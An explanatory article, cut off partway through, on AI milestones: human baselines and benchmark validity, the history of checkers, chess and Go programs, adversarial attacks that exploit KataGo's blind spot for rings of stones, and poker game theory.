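# AI milestones: the tasks used to measure progress toward human-level performance, and the ones proposed next

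## What makes a task a milestone of human-level performance?

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated task with a stated standard, and people take it as a sign of progress when a machine meets that standard. Examples include beating the world chess champion, winning a television quiz and passing a bar exam. The practice is about as old as the field. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who found "thinking" too hard to define, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test that a judge could run. Most milestones since then have followed his pattern of using a narrower task that is easier to measure as a proxy for a broad ability that is hard to measure. Chess was a proxy for reasoning, for example, and the bar exam is a proxy for practising law.

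Many recent milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. Most of these systems are language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, a language model will attempt almost anything a person can put into words, so there is no single obvious test for it. Researchers tend to overlook the difference between scoring well on a test and having the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report a good score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

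Tasks become milestones informally, but the famous ones have features in common. Chess and Go had champions whom the public already respected, and rating systems that let anyone place a machine among human players. People also widely believed that playing them well took intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes chess as a stand-in for thinking until 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A task also attracts more notice if experts have said it is decades away. Surveys of AI researchers collect such forecasts for named tasks and for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

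Researchers also choose tasks partly for convenience. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI says it tests its models on programming contests partly because a computer can grade the answers objectively.

### From below most people to perfect play

A common scale for machine performance has five steps. A machine may do worse than most people at a task, about as well as most people ("par"), better than most, or better than every human ("superhuman"). The top step is optimal performance, where no player could do better. Programs reached it long ago in noughts and crosses, and in 2007 in checkers. Chess programs play far better than any human, but nobody has shown that they play perfectly, and their ratings kept rising for years after they passed the best people.

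Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system with something like the full breadth of human ability. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme defines its middle levels by percentile. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everybody. The paper's table lists AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, as a virtuoso. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which describes the same scheme, rates AlphaGo superhuman, but only at Go.

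Defeating a champion in a match does not show that a program is better than every human, because a match is a small sample. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, does not call Deep Blue superhuman on the basis of its 1997 win. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov, then the highest-rated human, was rated 2851.

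### Which humans?

All of these steps except the last refer to people, so a claim of "human level" is only as reliable as its human baseline, which is the measured score of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Some well-known baselines were poor. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English-language understanding. The best systems had outscored people on six of them. On almost all of the ten, humans had answered only a sample of the questions that the machines answered, in one case 3% of them. The workers who set the human score on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, with two possible answers per question, the human error rate was 18.2%, which looks more like the result of haste or bad questions than the limit of human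 reading. The answer keys also contained mistakes, and a trained system can learn accidental patterns in an answer key that a person has no way to see. The results therefore don't show whether the systems could outscore a careful and decently paid reader.

Baselines have since improved, but they still mean very different things. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, the organisers recruited 486 members of the public. According to *VISTA* (2026), ten first-time players tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the upper-median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out anyone who got stuck. The baseline for GameWorld, another games benchmark, comes from two computer science graduate students. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant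 experience and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. Scoring "above the human baseline" therefore means using fewer actions than a typical successful newcomer in ARC-AGI-3, but beating the best of a few specialists in *TasteVal*.

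*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one standard comparison group for all tasks. It would be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The result would be a percentile, the share of the sample that the system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a slightly higher but much vaguer standard, "a well-educated adult". The 2026 paper makes the 99th percentile its top category, partly because the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is hard to estimate. The best person in a sample is also seldom the best person alive, so claims of superhuman ability are hard to support in fields without world rankings.

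Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the whole world as the reference group. They give each test question a difficulty level

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. An AI system's level would then mean the same thing in every subject. The trouble is p. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so they ask a language model to estimate the world's success rate from the results of people who did sit the test, along with a description of who those people were. They checked the method by predicting a full test sample from its subgroups, and the errors were low for the best version. That is reassuring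 about the samples they have, and less so about the billions of people no such test has reached.

### How wide is the human range?

Even with a perfect sample, "human level" would be a range. Chess players' Elo ratings are calculated from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. The ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record when AI Impacts compiled its figures. In one sitting of the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

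In 2020, AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to cross the human range in several tasks, which is one way to gauge how wide the range is. The chess estimate comes from the page already mentioned. The others come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020). StarCraft is a fast strategy video game. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the task is to name what is in each one, with five guesses allowed.

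| Task | Lower end of the range | Upper end of the range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Above the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner (1998) | Strong professional (2018) | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person (2012) | Trained person (2015) | 3 |

For draughts, the British name for checkers, AI Impacts gives over 30 years.

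The early dates are uncertain. The one for chess is based on a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source, and the one for StarCraft on private conversations with people who write game-playing bots. An error of five years would make little difference to the chess figure. The upper end for StarCraft is also uncertain, because how the machine compares with professionals depends on whether the rules let it issue commands faster than a human can.

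Comparing ImageNet's three years with 49 may exaggerate the acceleration, because the ImageNet baselines don't include top human performance. The "untrained" baseline is five people, the page's compilers and some friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no time limit. The "trained" baseline is the better of two annotators who had practised the categories, with an error rate of 5.1%. Few people sort photographs into ImageNet's categories as a hobby, as AI Impacts points out, so there are no champions and nobody knows how well a gifted person might do after years of practice. The three years therefore cover the gap between casual participants and a practised annotator, which in chess might be the gap between a beginner and a decent club player.

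The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein sit almost side by side on the full spectrum of possible minds, which suggests that a machine will pass quickly from one to the other. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this. Machines took decades to go from weak to champion play in several games, and human performance varies enormously on many tasks, even though human brains are nearly identical in design. The same page acknowledges that its best-documented cases are board games and that progress may go differently on other tasks.

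Language models have quickly crossed most of the range of human ability in competitive programming. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rating at the 11th percentile of competitors. Three successors, o1-preview, o1 and an early version of o3, reached the 62nd, 89th and 99.8th percentiles, all within about a year. The successors are "reasoning models", which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results) to work through a long chain of steps before answering. The best humans were still slightly ahead when OpenAI published the figures in February 2025. Crossing times depend on money and effort as well as the width of the range, so these results don't prove Yudkowsky's view that the range is narrow. But they do mean we can no longer safely assume that machines will take decades to go from a first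 passable attempt to beating nearly everyone, at least where a computer can check the answers.

### Newman's four tests

Once a machine has crossed the range, there is still the matter of whether the task was worth watching. Steve Newman, a software engineer, suggested in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from 2023, that a good milestone should meet four conditions:

1. It is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
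2. It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
3. It bears directly on the question of interest, and is not an easier proxy for it.
4. It has no degenerate solutions, meaning ways of meeting the letter of the task while missing its point.

The bar exam, which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 2023, meets the first condition very well because it has set questions and a pass mark. It does badly on the second, since a machine that passes changes nothing unless it can also do legal work. Newman criticises the exam most strongly on the third. A practising lawyer has to remember a client's affairs, reason reliably at length and stick to known facts, and GPT-4 was weak at all of these. The exam doesn't expose these weaknesses because the booklet contains everything a candidate needs to know about a case. On the fourth condition, Newman attributes the pass to GPT-4 having memorised a massive library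 of training material. A model may even have seen the test questions or answers during training, a problem that researchers call contamination.

The exam works for people because a human who can pass it almost always has an ordinary memory and some knowledge of the facts, so the examiners need not test for those. A machine can pass without having either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains construct validity, a term from psychology, as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can have construct validity for one kind of candidate but not for another.

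Milestones of the form "the first time an AI does X" are especially vulnerable to degenerate solutions. For example, a simple program called Racter was credited with a book in 1984. The book had 120 pages of short stories, aphorisms, poetry and imagined conversations, including a passage in which a jackal skips "happily and sloppily" while it watches a crow. Whatever interest the book attracted was because a computer had written it.

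Newman's conditions are hard to meet together. Real work satisfies the second and third, but it changes as AI improves. Suppose the milestone is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. As soon as AI can handle a kind of request, somebody will use it to clear them, leaving only the ones it cannot do, so the share stays near zero however good the AI becomes. Newman thought only two of his own proposals seemed to meet all the conditions, acing the Putnam and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam is debatable, because he presents it as a step that machines might manage before they can prove new theorems, which makes it sound rather like a proxy.

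### The AI effect

Newman also describes how people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. People look at how the program works, find nothing mysterious, and conclude that the test never required intelligence. Then they propose another test.

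People may be moving the goalposts when they stop counting a task as a milestone after a machine masters it. Scientific American reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that when a machine acquires an ability, people downgrade that ability to something merely mechanical to keep humanity special. The magazine's writer quotes a friend who thinks most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of 2025's systems humanlike.

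The other reading is that people learned they had been wrong to suppose that good chess required general reasoning. A mechanical search through possible moves, with rules of thumb for judging positions, turned out to play very good chess and be able to do nothing else. Continuing to treat chess as evidence of general reasoning would have meant ignoring this result.

Both things happen, and we can tell them apart by asking what other abilities people expected to come with the milestone. If they expected a champion chess program to be able to reason about other subjects, and it could not, they were right to treat chess as a less important milestone. But the complaint that a system is "only computation" would apply to any program, including one that did everything its critics had asked for, so it cannot be a lesson learned from one particular system.

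Whether a system counts as AGI now has commercial consequences. *A Definition of AGI* calls the term "a constantly moving goalpost", yet under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in 2026 that human-level general intelligence has arrived, according to a summary by Erika Johnson for the University of California. They weigh increasingly demanding evidence, much as one would with a person, and find that the leading language models meet both the conversational standard and the expert one, which includes gold-medal olympiad performance. They think general intelligence does not require the third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, since few humans would meet it. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been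 greatly exaggerated*, published in the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replies that much of this case rests on benchmarks, which test specific abilities under controlled conditions, and that success on them does not entail the generality that the term AGI originally stood for.

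## What did winning at checkers, chess and Go show?

Chess attracted the founders of computing before any computer could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who had founded information theory two years earlier, published a paper on programming a computer to play chess. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* describes it as the ground-breaking statement of the problem. Shannon chose chess partly for practical reasons. It has exact rules and a definite goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its moves from square to square suit a digital machine. He also had a philosophical reason. Most people believed that good chess took thought, so if a machine played it well, they would have to either accept that machines can think or narrow what they meant by "think". The computer scientist Monty Newborn describes a less deliberate choice in the Computer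 History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), saying that the pioneers wanted a problem on which to study how intelligent computers could be, and "somehow, they backed into chess".

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, wrote with their colleague Cliff Shaw in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The year before, in a lecture written with Newell, Simon had predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the passage. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of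 computer programs. He cautioned that there were still very few successful programs of the kind he had in mind, and said that several computers knew "the rudiments of chess".

The three men's own chess program, NSS, imitated how grandmasters play. It took more than an hour over each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Simon's predicted date was 30 years too early. The machine that beat the champion in 1997 used a method that Shannon had outlined in 1950, on much faster hardware. It did not model human thought, though *ComputerChess History* blames early researchers for grossly underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model electronically.

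### Searching the game tree

A game tree contains every move available now, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that in chess, a move by each side can be played in about 1,000 ways and that a game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. No computer will ever list them all, so a program has to stop searching after a few turns and estimate who is winning.

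It makes the estimate with an evaluation function, a formula that might count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five, and add something for a safe king. Positive scores favour the program and negative scores favour its opponent. The program scores the positions at the far end of its search and works backwards by a rule called minimax. If it is the opponent's turn in a position, the program assumes the opponent will pick the move with the lowest score, and gives the position that score. If it is the program's own turn, the position gets the highest score. At the current position, the program plays the move with the highest score.

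The work of searching ahead grows very quickly with each extra turn. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six turns ahead (three by each side) means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with much less work. Suppose the program has searched move A and found that it will be a pawn ahead after the opponent's best reply, a score of +1. It then turns to move B, where the first reply it checks wins one of the program's knights, a score of −3. The opponent could always choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than −3. Since A is already better, the program can skip the other 34 replies and reject B without calculating its exact score.

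How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it always happens to look at the best move first, the number of final positions it must score falls from bᵈ to

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where b is the number of moves per turn, d is the number of turns, and the brackets round d/2 up and down. For 35 moves and six turns this is 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749. The cost is now on the order of 35³, about 43,000, instead of 35⁶, and a program can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same effort. Real programs come fairly close to this by trying captures first, along with moves that did well in a shallower search. Several people hit on the idea independently. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno.

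Programmers still had to choose which moves to search. *Computer Chess Timeline* (2020) recounts that Shannon had distinguished "Type A" programs, which look at every variation to a given depth, from "Type B" programs, which look only at the important branches. People play the Type B way, and for years most programmers tried to make computers do the same, but their programs kept discarding the one move that mattered. In 1973 the leading American program, from Northwestern University, switched to Type A search, and for the next two decades chess programs improved largely because computers got faster.

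### Chinook and the end of checkers

Computers won at checkers first. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that improved by playing against a copy of itself, an early case of self-play, but it never threatened the best players. The first program to do so was Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began developing in 1989. It combined alpha-beta search with a library of openings and a database that gave the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left.

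Their target was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Tinsley beat Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In their rematch in Boston in August 1994, the first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because he was ill, and Chinook took the man-machine world title by forfeit. He died of cancer the following year, so it was never settled whether Chinook could have beaten him in a full match.

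In 2007 Schaeffer's team announced that they had solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and forwards from the opening until each line of play reached a position in that database. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10¹⁴ of them, for much the same reason that pruning works. To show that a side can hold a draw, you need only one good answer to each opposing move.

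A program that follows the checkers proof cannot lose, which no match result could establish. The proof applies only to checkers, though, and hardly any of the 18 years of work behind it would help a machine do another task.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips designed specially for chess. It examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. At that speed, it could get through the 1.8 billion lines in the example above in 9 to 18 seconds, even without pruning. In practice, it looked about 12 turns ahead in three minutes, and much further along forcing lines such as repeated checks.

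IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in 1996, but won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, then resigned the second in a position where analysts soon pointed out he might have been able to force a draw. After three draws, he made a mistake in the opening of the last game and resigned after 19 moves. He suspected that a human had helped the machine in game two, which IBM denied. IBM also turned down his request for another match and retired Deep Blue.

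This is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, but much stronger evidence that a program can play champion-level chess without solving problems the way people do. Simon and Newell had expected that a champion program would have to reproduce some of the ways people solve problems. People then stopped treating chess as a test of thought, which is the best-known example of the AI effect.

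### Why the same method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other. A group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it.

Go's difficulty for computers is usually explained by the number of moves, but its positions are also hard to evaluate. A typical position offers about 250 moves, so six turns give 250⁶, or roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁴, sequences of moves, over 130,000 times as many as in chess. Ideal pruning cuts this to about 31 million, which Deep Blue's chips could have searched in well under a second had they been built for Go. But a fight over a single group can last for dozens of turns, so a program that stops after six has to judge an unfinished position. In chess, counting the pieces gives a decent first guess at who is ahead. In Go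 the stones are all alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive and how they will affect other parts of the board much later. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were more qualitative and mysterious than those of chess. Nobody could write them down as a formula for evaluating positions, and without a good formula even a deep search plays badly.

As late as 1998, strong Go players could give programs 25 or more handicap stones (extra stones placed on the board for the weaker player at the start) and still win. The first real advance came in 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search. His program judged a position by playing many quick, mostly random games from it to the end and counting its wins, instead of scoring the position with a formula. It then spent more time on the moves that were doing well. Coulom's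 program Crazy Stone beat a top-grade professional in 2013, though with a four-stone head start.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, kept Coulom's tree search in its program AlphaGo and added judgement learned by neural networks. These are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples.

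The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted 57% of them correctly. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. When it was trained on many positions from the same game, which all share a result, it had tended to memorise games instead of learning to judge positions.

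The search brought the two together by repeating four steps thousands of times for each move:

1. Start at the current position and walk down the tree. At each point, take the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of times the search has reached this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant.
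2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate who is winning there, by averaging the value network's answer with the result of one quick game played to the end.
4. Carry the estimate back up the tree and update Q and n for every move along the way.

At first P dominates the formula, so the search tries moves that the policy network rates as likely. As n grows, that term shrinks and the results count for more. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The policy network limits how wide the search has to go and the value network limits how deep, which addresses both of the problems that earlier programs couldn't solve. DeepMind reported that when AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

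Fan was far below the best players in the world. Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles, was one of the best, and he expected to beat AlphaGo easily. AlphaGo won their five-game match 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016.

Two moves became famous. Most professionals would not have considered the first, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, and Google DeepMind puts the odds against anyone playing it at 10,000 to 1. It gives the same odds for the second, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several more moves before it fell sharply. Lee called the win "invaluable", according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016), and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses.

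### The forecasts for chess and Go

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | Within 10 years | 40 years |
| Piet Hut, 1997: a computer will beat humans at Go | 100 years, perhaps more | 19 years |
| Coulom, 2014: a computer will beat the best at Go | About 10 years | Under 2 years |

Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, gave his forecast to the New York Times a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory. He was not a Go programmer, so his error doesn't tell us much about expert judgement. Coulom's error tells us more, because he had invented the best method then available, though he added that he disliked making predictions. His forecast of ten years looked reasonable for a program that still needed a four-stone handicap against a professional. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, likewise writes that AlphaGo's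 success came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

Simon was far too optimistic, having taken a few promising programs as a sign that the hard part was over. Hut and Coulom were far too pessimistic about Go. They seem to have projected the progress of existing methods, which would have been a sound way to forecast chess after 1973 but could not account for the invention of a new method.

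### Learning without human games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players' moves. In October 2017, a few months after it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

Most strong Go programs since then have learned in the same way, including KataGo, a free program that many professionals use for practice and analysis. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe its training in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. One network has two outputs, a "policy head" that suggests moves and a "value head" that estimates the chance of winning. The program plays itself, using tree search to choose each move. Training then adjusts the policy head to match the search's choices, and the value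 head to predict who won. Search nearly always improves on the network's first guess, so the network learns from a slightly better player than itself, and the improved network then improves the next round of search.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applied this method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its designers gave it the rules but no strategy. In chess it trained for nine hours on 44 million games and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network to it, so the best chess programs now also depend on learned evaluation of positions.

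AlphaZero's training method carried over from game to game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the chess network could not play Go. The method also needed exact rules, a clear winner and an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, more than any human could play in a lifetime. A 2016 survey of AI researchers included a separate milestone for beating the best Go players after only as many practice games as a human plays.

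### Was it only search?

Many people dismissed Deep Blue's victory as fast arithmetic, arguing that the machine looked at so many positions that it didn't need to understand chess. This is mostly fair, but Deep Blue also had some chess judgement that people had built into it. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 adjustable features, which the engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

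Go was the obvious next test for anyone who took that view, since fast search had already failed at it. AlphaGo passed the test by learning to judge positions, and researchers have since estimated how much of later programs' strength comes from that judgement alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with no search, simply playing the move its network suggests, is about as good as a top-100 European player. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 "visits" per move, where a visit is roughly one position that the search examines. Deep Blue examined more than a million times as many positions every second, so sheer speed can't explain KataGo's play.

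Search still matters a great deal. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with search, high enough to beat every human, and at 3,055 without it, roughly equal to Fan Hui. Human players also combine an instinct for promising moves with some reading ahead, so AlphaGo's overall method was much more like a person's than Deep Blue's was.

AlphaGo showed that a program could play Go at champion level without anything close to human-like general intelligence, just as Deep Blue had shown for chess. Before 2016, some researchers had speculated that Go would require such intelligence. AlphaGo also provided evidence, which Deep Blue had not, that a machine can acquire the kind of judgement that experts have but can't put into words, provided it can practise enough against a clear standard of success.

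### How far ahead are the machines?

Go's handicap system gives a rough measure of the gap between two players, because the weaker one can start with extra stones until the sides are level. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He also had five hours to play, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*. Shin lost the first game. He won the second by 4½ points after 290 moves and nearly five hours, becoming the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to the South Korean journalist Cheon (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He won the third by 11½ points, avoiding fights and securing territory.

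Shin Jinseo won his series against KataGo with a handicap. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match by a Go teaching site, explains that the organisers chose the stones and time limits to give each side a roughly equal chance, because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. Even so, few people in the Go world had expected Shin to win more than one game, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls the result surprising and encouraging. Lee Sedol told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that since retiring he had lost to AI even with two stones, and had only just won when the machine had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. On this evidence, the best human and KataGo with little time per move are about two stones apart, though three games can't measure the gap precisely.

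### Programs that lose to bad players

All this concerns opponents trying to play good Go. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no other advantage and could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the strict scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but these wins were close to a technicality, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass prevented them. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds and captures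 the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The second attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting far above human strength. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, even though it beats a program that beats professionals.

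People can use the trick too, so KataGo is superhuman only against opponents who don't know about the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, whereas Shin, a far stronger player, needed to receive two. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

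The flaw was hard to repair, even though it was narrow and people could explain it to a beginner. Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions where the trap was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same trick.

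Tseng and colleagues tested this defence further, along with two others. By May 2024 KataGo had been through more than twice as much of the special training, but a new attacker still won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another attacker found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version and could get it to give away two stones for nothing. For the second defence, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but lost 42% of games to the last one, again at 65,536 visits. A completely new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training had given some protection.

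Their third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it might therefore misjudge very large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design without that restriction. The program reached roughly the level of the best humans but lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker that used the ring.

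The network design does not seem to be the cause, so they suspect self-play. A program that trains only against an equally strong opponent with the same style is unlikely to explore the clumsy plans that a much weaker player might try. They suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, but finding new attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

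## What did poker and video games test that board games did not?

Checkers, chess and Go are games of perfect information, in which both players can see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because each player holds cards that the others can't see. John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, thought this made poker much more like life. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, by Bowling, Burch and colleagues, quotes him as saying that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception."

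Video games could require a program to work from screen pixels, act several times a second, wait thousands of actions to learn whether a plan had worked, or cooperate with teammates.

### Why a poker player has to mix strategies

Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker, has a deck of three cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players each put in a chip and take one card. A player can then pass or bet a second chip. If one player bets, the other can fold and lose one chip, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

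Suppose you hold the 2 and your opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if your opponent has the 1 and is bluffing, and loses two if your opponent has the 3. If q is the probability that the bet is a bluff, calling is worth 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, on average. This equals −1, the same as folding, when q is 1/4. It's better to always call if more than a quarter of your opponent's bets are bluffs, and to always fold if fewer are, in which case your opponent's 3s will earn very little. Your opponent therefore does best when exactly one bet in four is a bluff, chosen at random so that you can't spot a pattern.

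A mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. Two players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in any favoured seat. Chess players don't need to randomize, because a good chess move is good however often they play it.

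The kind of search that worked in chess also fails when information is hidden. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret before the second. A program that looks one move ahead, and assumes the second player will choose each reply a third of the time, finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero. It might then play rock every time, and a real opponent would switch to paper. Likewise, the value of a poker position depends on which cards each player might hold, which in turn depends on how they would have played their other possible hands.

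### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs look for an equilibrium by regret minimisation. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches the idea with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a game. If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so your regret for not playing paper is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, so your regret for not playing scissors is 1 − (−1) = 2. Regret matching sets your next probabilities in proportion to these regrets: a third for paper, two thirds for scissors and zero for rock.

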